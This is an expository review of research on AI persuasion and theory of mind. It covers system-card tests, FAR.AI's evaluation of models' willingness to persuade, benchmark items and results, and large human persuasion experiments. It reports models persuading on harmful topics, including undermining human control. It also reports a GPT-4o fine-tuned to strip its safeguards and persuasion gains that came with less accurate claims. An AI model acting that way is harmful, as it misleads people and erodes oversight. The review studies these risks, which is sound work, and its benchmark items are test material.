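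Another OpenAI test did use people. Participants saw two short political messages, written by different models for the same side, and chose the more persuasive one. GPT-4o beat o3-mini, despite being the weaker coder. GPT-4o and o1 were nearly even, and the winner differed between system cards. In the o1 card, which used the version without safety training, o1 won 47.1% of comparisons; in the o3-mini card, it won 53.3%. The released o1 refused to write the messages. OpenAI says the GPT-4o version in its tests had been trained on more data about what users prefer. That may be why it wrote so persuasively, since learning which answers people like is closer to learning what convinces them than learning to solve equations is. However, choosing a message as the more persuasive of two doesn't show that it changed the participant's mind.

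### The end of OpenAI's series and the tests at Google and xAI

By February 2025, OpenAI was rethinking these tests. It argued that real influence also depends on personalisation, distribution at scale and repeated contact over time, none of which the tests captured. The GPT-4.5 card leaves out ChangeMyView. Two months later, OpenAI published the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under a revised risk framework whose three tracked categories are biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI now handles persuasion outside that framework, through rules on political use and investigations of misuse. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists seven main findings, none of them about persuasive skill.

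OpenAI's three persuasion tests have no comparable scores after GPT-4.5, so they cannot show whether persuasion kept up with the steep rise in time horizons that followed.

Google DeepMind tests manipulation on human participants, which avoids the problem of an artificial target. In its studies, people talk with a model about topics in public policy, finance and health, and the researchers look for changes in what the participants believe and do. Google DeepMind uses these studies as the basis for its checks on new releases, including Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, 2026).

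Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier Gemini models. The same report found progress on technical tasks. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the Gemini 2.5 models at machine-learning research tasks, and it solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, though it solved none of the 13 in a newer set.

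Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, report that the average odds of belief change in Google's results roughly doubled between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. The increase was not statistically significant because the error bars were so wide, some of them spanning almost the entire chart. They think the most likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro really is more persuasive. That is a fair reading of the averages, but the data hardly distinguish a large gain from none. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that Gemini's social ability stalled while its technical ability improved.

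Small improvements in persuasion are much harder to detect than small improvements in coding, because a coding test can run thousands of attempts overnight, while a persuasion study needs thousands of people. Suppose 10% of people change their minds after talking to the old model and 18% after talking to the new one. A study would need about 290 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold. If the new model convinced only 12%, the study would need about 3,800 people per model. The difficulty of detecting small gains could explain some of the apparent lag in social ability.

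xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation. It treats manipulation as a dual-use capability, meaning one with both harmless and harmful applications, alongside cybersecurity and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The card's tests of malicious use and loss of control, which concern how the model behaves, are separate. The division roughly matches the one between ability and willingness.

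### How willing models are to persuade

The research organisation FAR.AI directly measures models' willingness to persuade. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which covers 600 topics in six categories, ranging from harmless facts and opinions, such as whether cake is better than pie, through controversial issues and conspiracy theories to undermining human control and serious crimes. The test instructs a model to persuade a user of a claim, and a second model plays the user. A third model reads the conversation and judges whether the tested model tried to persuade. The score counts attempts regardless of their quality, so it does not measure skill.

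In August 2025, many leading models complied with requests to persuade, even on clearly harmful topics. GPT-4o refused only 10–40% of the time, depending on the topic. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade in around 30% of the most serious cases. After FAR.AI reported its findings to Google, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 agreed to argue for extreme positions over 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions.

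The follow-up in February 2026 found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost stopped attempting persuasion on clearly harmful topics. They still refused only 15–20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on undermining human control. Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, attempted persuasion on about 90% of the clearly harmful topics, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

That reversal depends heavily on the model's reasoning level. The 90% figure comes from Gemini 3 Pro at its low level, and at the high level the rate fell to about 25%, below its predecessor's. The wording of the prompt mattered less. When Kowal and colleagues removed a sentence presenting the task as research and another urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, the rate was still 75%. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the reasoning level made almost no difference. Across the past year's Gemini Pro releases, the rate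 rose and fell sharply without a clear trend. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash complied less often than Gemini 3 Pro.

Technical ability does not swing like this from one release to the next. The swings suggest that willingness to persuade depends mostly on post-training choices. The GPT and Claude results show that a developer can reduce it to nearly zero in a model that is still strong at coding. The model's persuasive skill may well remain intact. After Kowal and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on harmful examples to break its safeguards, the model almost never refused, even on topics such as human trafficking and mass murder.

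## Theory-of-mind tests with fixed answers

Theory-of-mind tests look more like mathematics exams than other social tests do. Each question has one right answer, so a program can mark the responses, and models are unlikely to refuse harmless questions such as where someone left an object. Researchers can therefore test dozens of models, including pairs that differ mainly in whether they had reasoning training. However, a model can often reach the right answer without working out what anyone believes.

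### Three items and their shortcuts

The items below come from ToMi, a test with stories generated by a rule-based program. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) prints them with a few irrelevant sentences that the table leaves out.

| Type | Story | Question | Right answer | Shortcut that also works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Noah and Nathan are in the garden, and a banana is in the basket. Nathan leaves. Noah moves the banana to the suitcase. | Where will Nathan look for the banana? | Basket | Name the first place |
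| True belief | Elizabeth and Carter are in the cellar, and the slippers are in a crate. Elizabeth moves them to a container. Carter leaves. | Where will Carter look for the slippers? | Container | Name the last place |
| Second-order false belief | Ella and Oliver are in the laundry, and the slippers are in a box. Ella leaves. Oliver moves the slippers to a basket. | Where does Ella think that Oliver will look? | Box | Name the first place, or ignore Oliver |

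True-belief controls matter because a model could get every false-belief item right by always naming the first location. That model would get every true-belief item wrong, and one that always named the last location would do the reverse. Either would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of both items.

Another weakness of the second-order item is that a model could answer "box" by ignoring Oliver and just reporting where Ella thinks the slippers are. To rule that out, test writers could change the story so that Oliver leaves the room and Ella watches someone else move the slippers. Ella would then know that they are in the basket but expect Oliver to look in the box.

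### From GPT-3 to human-level claims

In 2022, GPT-3 did poorly even on simple items. Sap and colleagues found that it answered at most 60% of ToMi's questions about beliefs correctly, where guessing would score 50%. Some of its errors came from naming an object's latest location. It scored 90–100% on questions about where objects really were. On SocialIQa, a three-option test about motives and feelings in everyday situations, it scored 55%, more than 30 points below people. The largest version of GPT-3 was only slightly better than the smaller ones, so Sap and colleagues doubted that scale alone would produce theory of mind.

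GPT-4 did much better. Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that no model could have memorised them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do (*Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reviews other comparisons, which placed large commercial models level with older children and with adults.

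Tomer Ullman cast doubt on such results by making small changes to the stories. In one story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", cannot see inside and so believes it holds chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original stories but failed the altered ones, which suggests it had recognised a familiar type of story and given the usual answer.

### Scores in 2026

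*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on more than 8,000 four-option items of 46 types. Llama 2 models from mid-2023 scored 45–55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, from late 2025, scored above 80%. Theory of mind has clearly improved, but the test is poorly suited to measuring how fast. On most questions of the older types, 90–100% of the models' answers are right, so better models have little room to score higher.

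GPT-5.1 also wrote most of the questions, working from examples by the research team. When its answer differed from the human annotators', the team revised or discarded the question. This probably inflates GPT-5.1's score a little, because it removes some of the questions the model gets wrong.

Questions about perception, such as what another person can see from where they are standing, were the main exception. The median score on them was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so models must have picked some of the wrong options more often than chance.

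*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger comparison, but its results are harder to interpret. It tested a dozen mostly small or cheap models on 11,117 questions from nine tests. GPT-5.6-Luna, run at low reasoning effort, scored 70.9%, while a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 71.6%. That version of GPT-3.5 also beat the newer GPT-4o-mini on eight of the nine tests. Memorised answers cannot fully explain this, because two of those eight tests appeared in 2025 and 2026, after the model's release. It would be unwise to conclude from such an odd ranking that theory of mind has not improved since 2023. Neither study included a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra, so neither covers the period in which mathematical scores rose fastest.

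### Size and the word "thinks"

Researchers can study open models more closely because they know the models' sizes and can see the probability each model gives to every possible next word. Two studies in 2026 used the same 192 passages, made from 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. In one scenario, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study, with or without Ed seeing. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence, either "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the". The model passes if it gives the right room the higher probability. The versions also vary which room is mentioned first and which is mentioned last, so that the order doesn't reveal the answer.

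*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models and found that accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The average model scored 56%, while people scored 83%. If that trend held, models would need to be about 2,000 times larger to close the gap through size alone. But the best model, which scored 74.5%, had 13 billion parameters, less than half as many as the largest.

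Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models and separated the false-belief items from the true-belief ones. Larger models did better on false belief and worse on true belief. The table gives their results for OLMo 2, a family of fully open models, at the end of pre-training. The last row is the plain average of the other four.

| Accuracy (%) by number of parameters | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
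|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |
| Average | 52 | 57 | 64 | 73 |

On false-belief items alone, accuracy rises from 27% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, but with the controls included, it rises only from 52% to 73%. The results differ because the verb affects the answer far more than what Ed saw. For example, when the sentence contains "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model picks the old location 94% of the time if Ed missed the move and 81% of the time if he watched it.

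The likely cause is that people tend to write "Ed thinks" when Ed may be wrong and "Ed knows" when he is right. To test this, Kouwenhoven and colleagues recorded how the internal activity of one OLMo 2 model differed between matching passages with and without "thinks". They then added that difference to the model's activity while it read passages with an action verb. Its accuracy rose on false belief and fell on true belief, as it does when the passage contains "thinks". People have the same bias, and Trott and colleagues found it about as strong in people as in the middle of their sample of models. But people respond much more strongly than the models to whether the character saw the move.

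Instruction tuning reduced the verb's interference, partly by improving performance on false-belief items with an action verb. Reasoning-focused training raised overall accuracy but made the interference worse. In the fitted statistical model, this training further reduced the odds of a right answer on those same false-belief items by about two-thirds.

That is weak evidence against any carry-over from technical training. Only two of the model families had versions trained for reasoning. More importantly, the researchers scored only the very next word, so the reasoning models had no chance to reason before answering.

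### Reasoning models and their siblings

A fairer test lets the models write out their reasoning and compares them with siblings that answer directly. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, did this with nine models on three tests:

- ToMBench asks about beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions in short stories.
- ToMATO presents a conversation between two role-playing models and asks what one of them thought or felt. The answer key comes from private thoughts that the role-players wrote down as they talked.
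- HiToM follows an object through several moves as characters leave one by one, some of whom deceive the others. The hardest questions are fourth-order, which means that they nest four minds, and each question has 15 options.

In each table cell, the first score is for the model without reasoning and the second is for its counterpart with reasoning. The two Qwen3 pairs are the cleanest comparison because each pair is a single network tested with reasoning off and on.

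| Pair | ToMBench (%) | ToMATO (%) | HiToM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 79.7 → 80.3 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 60.7 → 54.7 |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 79.7 → 81.8 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 60.7 → 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 76.3 → 80.1 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 69.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.4 → 72.9 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 55.8 → 48.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4 → 77.5 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 58.6 → 68.0 |
| Average change | +2.8 | −2.9 | −1.0 |

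Reasoning models score higher than non-reasoning models in every comparison on ToMBench and lower in every comparison on ToMATO, with mixed results on HiToM. DeepSeek-R1 is clearly better than DeepSeek-V3 at mathematics and code, so any advantage that carries over to these tests is small by comparison.

The gain from reasoning also varies by type of question. On ToMBench's belief questions, reasoning adds about 6 points on average, with gains of 18 for Qwen3-8B and 9 for DeepSeek. On its questions about desires, the average gain is zero. Working out who believes what from a list of events resembles a logic problem, which is often not true of working out what someone wants.

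The HiToM results need more caution because a cap on output length may have cut off many of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 answered only 20% of the fourth-order questions correctly, against 61% for DeepSeek-V3. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation backfires on hard social questions, and they also cite o3's fall from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at its highest. But they capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever a model's settings allowed, and DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English.

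Their follow-up experiments fit that explanation at least as well as their own. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above the 55.8% it scored with reasoning off. Removing the 15 options raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1%. Gong and colleagues think the options lead a reasoning model to look for one that fits instead of deducing the answer. But without options to go through, the model also has less to write. Some written reasoning does help on this test, since asking DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step raised its score by 6 points.

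The cap probably matters less on ToMATO, where answers are shorter, but the reversal there is fragile too. In another experiment, Gong and colleagues cut the reasoning short once a model had repeatedly written "wait", which they took as a sign that it had begun to second-guess itself. Qwen3-8B then scored 70.0% and Qwen3-32B 72.4%, both within a point of their scores without reasoning. Small gaps are doubtful anyway, because the same model's HiToM baseline differs by 3 to 6 points between two of the paper's experiments.

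Even a tie on ToMATO would be informative, since it would mean that a great deal of extra reasoning didn't improve the score. One item may explain why. Liam presses his friend Ethan to admit what is bothering him, and the model being tested must identify how Liam feels. The options include frustration that Ethan is hiding something and anxiety about raising a sensitive subject. Both are plausible, and the correct answer depends on what a role-playing model happened to write down, which a longer chain of thought can't deduce.

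### Robustness to rewording

A second comparison favours reasoning more clearly. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude with its reasoning on and off, along with three other reasoning models. Claude scored 100% on the classic false-belief stories either way, but on 14 new questions modelled on Ullman's alterations, it earned 10 points with reasoning and 7 without.

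In one of these, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box holds shoes. When asked why, it corrected the mistake, which earned half a point. De Haan and colleagues infer that the model already had the ability and that reasoning made it more reliable. Three points on 14 questions is weak evidence, but the example supports their reading.

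Reasoning did not fully remove the shortcut. In another altered story, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu would see the flower when he walked in, but every model predicted that he would look on the chest. Claude's summary of its reasoning described the story as a classic false-belief task. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they cannot picture the scene, but the models would make the same error if they mistook the story for the familiar one.

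They also reprint results that Kim and colleagues collected in 2025 on FANToM, a test built on conversations that people join and leave. A model gets credit for a story only if it answers every question about it correctly. GPT-4o did this for 11% of stories, DeepSeek-R1 for 38% and o1-preview for 44%. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, never got above 2%, so reasoning training does not guarantee consistency.

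The two papers can both be right, because average accuracy and consistency are different measures. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and every story has five questions. If the first model's errors fall at random, it gets all five right in 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of stories. If the second model's errors all fall in the same 20% of stories, it gets all five right in the other 80%. Reasoning could therefore make a model much more consistent while leaving its average on ToMBench or ToMATO almost unchanged.

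An average can also hide gains when a model gets worse on other questions, as in Kim and colleagues' results on a reworded version of ToMi. When o3-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false-belief questions but fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on true-belief questions, so its average stayed at 64%. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found the same lean towards false beliefs in first guesses, but o3-mini showed it even with time to reason. In o1, more effort raised accuracy on true-belief questions from 37% to 49% and barely changed it on the other questions.

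Technical training seems to help models with one part of theory of mind, tracking who knows what when the wording is tricky. There is little evidence that it helps them infer feelings or wishes, and in some models it strengthens the tendency to predict that people will be wrong.

### Acting on a belief

Identifying what someone believes is of little use in a negotiation unless the model acts on it. Chung and colleagues tested a small step in that direction with SimpleToM, a set of stories in which the reader must infer that a character lacks some fact. For example, a shopper might pick up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour, and the model must predict whether they will pay for it or complain. Jev, a model built to choose quickly among given options, predicted the behaviour correctly 65% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 80.5% when the researchers added the question of whether the character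 was aware of the hidden fact, without answering it. With this prompt, Jev could often use the character's ignorance to predict their behaviour, which it had not done unprompted.

Models get even less help in live conversation. A test item specifies who saw what and which belief to infer, and often lists the possible answers. A negotiator has to decide which of the other side's beliefs matter, ask questions to find out what they are, and revise its guesses after each reply. Chung and colleagues describe an earlier system, ToM-agent, that attempts this in simulated conversations about donating to charity. It keeps several guesses about its partner's beliefs and wishes, compares the replies it predicted with those it gets, and bases its next message on the guess with the highest confidence. Chung and colleagues' test covers only the choice among guesses, not writing them or updating them from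 turn to turn.

A score on a fixed-answer test could therefore be too high or too low as a guide to how well a model does in live conversation. If a model read its partner correctly 80% of the time and a single misreading spoiled the conversation, it would get through eight turns only 17% of the time. But a real partner also objects, explains and answers questions, which gives the model chances to recover that it doesn't get on the test. The score is an even weaker guide to influence, since a model may persuade people without planning around their beliefs.

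## Randomised experiments on persuading people

The direct way to measure a model's influence is to let it argue with people and see whether they change their minds. Since late 2024, researchers have done this with tens of thousands of participants. Larger models are usually more persuasive, but post-training can matter more than size. Models have also beaten expert human persuaders, apparently by giving people more information than a human can type in the same time.

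### How the experiments work

Most of these experiments use the same design as the earlier example about banning cars from a city centre. People rate a political statement before and after a conversation, and the persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group. A computer assigns people to the groups at random.

The experiment needs a control group because people's answers drift when someone asks them the same question twice. Random assignment makes the drift about equal in both groups, so it cancels out in the subtraction. An *active control*, like the conversation about cooking in that example, also removes the effects of the chat itself, such as boredom or goodwill towards the researchers.

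Researchers also adjust for each person's first rating, which makes the estimate more precise. Suppose final ratings have a standard deviation of 28 points and correlate at 0.8 with first ratings. First ratings then account for 64% of the variance in final ratings, so with 1,000 people in each group, the adjustment reduces the margin of error from about 2.5 points to 1.5.

Random assignment gives strong evidence about the effects of whatever the researchers assign, such as the model, its instructions or the length of its messages. It can't show why one company's model persuades better than another's, because the models differ in size, data and post-training at once.

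### Model size and post-training

A 2024 comparison of 24 models found that increasing model size brought diminishing gains in persuasiveness, but it tested only single messages, so the models could not answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on conversations, run between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than when people read a 200-word message it had written.

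To study the effect of model size, the researchers plotted each model's persuasive effect against the logarithm of its effective compute, leaving out versions they had trained to persuade. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). But companies that build bigger models may also do better post-training, so the slope could reflect both size and post-training.

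To separate the two, Hackenburg and colleagues took open models that had only been pre-trained and gave them all the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The slope among these models was 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25). The models ranged from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, roughly a 5,000-fold range in compute, so the slope implies a gain of nearly 7 points from smallest to largest. This is good evidence that more pre-training makes a model more persuasive even without any special effort to make it so.

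Among models with their developers' own post-training, the slope was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval includes the slope for the open models, but the two slopes differed significantly when compared directly. The table gives the four most relevant results. The last column starts from the older GPT-4o and adds 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

| Model | Estimated compute (GPT-4o = 1) | Persuasive effect (points) | Predicted from size alone (points) |
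|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1 | 8.62 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 1 | 11.76 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.51 | 9.80 |
| Grok 3 | 12 | 9.05 | 10.35 |

The newer GPT-4o beat both of the larger models. In a direct comparison, it also beat the older GPT-4o by 3.50 points, although the researchers believe the two versions differ only in post-training. The post-training update therefore improved persuasion slightly more than a hundredfold increase in compute, which is predicted to add 3.19 points.

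These results don't establish that persuasion can rise without technical ability. OpenAI keeps its methods secret, and the experiments included no coding or mathematics tests, so the same update may have improved those skills too. The sample also contained none of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, so the results can't show whether the training behind most of the recent progress in mathematics makes models more persuasive.

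### Training and prompting a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one that this *reward model* scored highest.

The filter added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of open models. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The filter did not change the small model's network, so its persuasiveness rose while its coding ability stayed the same. However, a much larger model chose among the replies.

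Companies' own models gained only 0.63 points on average from the filter. Their replies may have been too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

The 2.32-point gain supports the view that models have had too little practice at persuasion. Feedback from tens of thousands of conversations improved the open models more than a tenfold increase in compute would have. However, the type of training matters. When the researchers trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, the gain was only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse with 835 participants. Imitating persuasive arguments helped, and further training on which arguments had worked best added nothing.

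Reinforcement learning may also make models more persuasive. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Llama model whenever it moved another model's stated opinion in the desired direction. It became about as persuasive as much larger models, and the training also helped it persuade types of listener it had not practised on. But all the listeners were language models. Human reviewers found the changes of opinion plausible, which is much weaker evidence than changes in people's own opinions.

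Instructions alone also had a large effect. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as possible, and the others described strategies such as storytelling or appealing to the participant's moral values. The best prompt, which told the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence, produced an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Two strategies from political psychology, moral reframing and deep canvassing (drawing out someone's views before arguing), did worse than the basic prompt.

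Tailoring the argument to the individual added a surprisingly small 0.43 points on average. Some models received the participant's own explanation of their view, and others also received details such as age, education and party.

The changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. GPT-4o, using web search, checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and rated 81% accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% under the other prompts to 62% under the information prompt. That model's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower than its less persuasive predecessor's. In the open models, the reward model's filter lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

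False claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive, though. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, its accuracy fell a little further, but it became no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests that a model asked for more and more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones.

The typical model of early 2025 was well below any limit that the audience may place on persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which combinations of model, prompt and training would persuade best. In conversations that used those combinations, the effect was 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and it reached 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

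### Models against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled people. Its four experiments, run from October 2025 to May 2026, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The researchers gave the models the information prompt from the earlier study and used an active control, in which ChatGPT-4o discussed a neutral topic.

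The human persuaders had strong incentives to do well. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The best laypeople came from a tournament that started with 1,154 entrants. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

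| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI led them by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 points, the figure in the table, afterwards. Both figures compare the debaters with the AI in the same experiment. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, whereas the AI averaged 13.9 in those two experiments.

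The AI also outperformed human persuaders when real money was involved. In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. Most of Claude's advantage came from larger gifts, though more people also gave something. A decision over £1 is a poor guide to what people would do with their savings or their vote.

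Most of these effects faded. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the later study, people who had discussed a political issue were contacted again in September 2026, five to ten months after the discussion. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. The small remaining shift in political views suggests that people had not simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

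### Whether newer models persuade more

Hackenburg and colleagues tested six models against humans. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the most persuasive, ahead of GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. Opus 4.1 is older than GPT-5.4, so the developer seems to have mattered at least as much as the release date. Opus 4.1 is also a much weaker coder than the models of 2026.

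The average effect shows no obvious gain over time either. The first two experiments ran around November 2025, before Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 came out, and the AI's effect averaged 13.9 points. Adding the third experiment, from spring 2026, lowers the pooled average to about 12.9. The researchers found no meaningful difference between the experiments, and some participants took part in more than one, which may have made them harder to persuade the second time. Even so, a large jump in persuasion between the two generations of models should have raised the average.

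Other evidence supports a link with general ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between models' general capability and their success in conversations on nine controversial topics. Advanced reasoning models did markedly better.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) has the most useful comparison of successive releases. The study tested seven models on 19,145 people in two rounds, in August and November 2025. The issues were a $15 minimum wage in the United States and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. The study measured the percentage of people who ended up on the model's side, compared with a control group, so its numbers are not on the same scale as those above.

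The two rounds are hard to compare directly because the models always argued for lower fees and against the higher wage in August, but argued against whatever the participant believed in November. Grok 4 took part in both rounds, so the table uses it as a reference point and shows how many percentage points each developer's model was ahead of it in August and in November.

| Models | Lead on immigration | Lead on minimum wage |
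|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6 → 7.3 | 3.2 → 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 | 0.2 → 3.8 | −1.0 → 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3 | 2.1 → 3.2 | 1.4 → 2.9 |

All six leads grew. On the minimum wage, the margin of error for each change is about 5 points, so no single row is strong evidence, and the immigration figures are even less precise. The changes are not independent, because one bad result for Grok 4 in November would have inflated all of them. I would not estimate a rate of progress from this table, but it weakly suggests that newer models are more persuasive.

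Grok 4 is a counterexample to a close link between persuasiveness and technical ability. According to xAI, it scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad expert-level test, about twice o3's score a few months earlier. Yet in November it was the least persuasive of the four models on both issues.

These experiments show no increase in persuasiveness as steep as the rise in FrontierMath scores. The difference may be partly due to people's stubbornness, but the results don't support the idea that persuasion has been improving at a similar pace.

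### Slowing the AI down

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested why the AI was beating elite debaters. In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI sent 294 words in less than a second. The researchers then ran a version in which the AI had to wait about as long as a debater and write about as much.

The delay was easy to impose, but models follow instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day:

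target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the average length they wanted, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the sample already collected. If they wanted 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample, the new target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. By the end, the slowed AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per message.

| | Words per message | Delay (seconds) | Effect compared with unrestricted AI (points) |
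|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies eliminated its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations had as many turns as before, so the drop was not due to people losing patience and leaving. The model's weights were also the same in both versions, so the restriction removed about 4 points of persuasion without changing the model's technical skill. The test can't show whether length or speed mattered more because it limited both together.

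The most likely explanation is that the conversations contained less information, as the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false.

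The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, however. Coaching raised the debaters' average by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies that they went from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5. The slowed AI made 12 but only tied with them. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the step from 12 claims down to 4.6 is nearly as large as the step from 37 to 12, so the debaters should have trailed the AI by around 3.6 points. The debaters therefore seem to have been more persuasive per claim than the AI, perhaps because they chose better arguments or explained them better.

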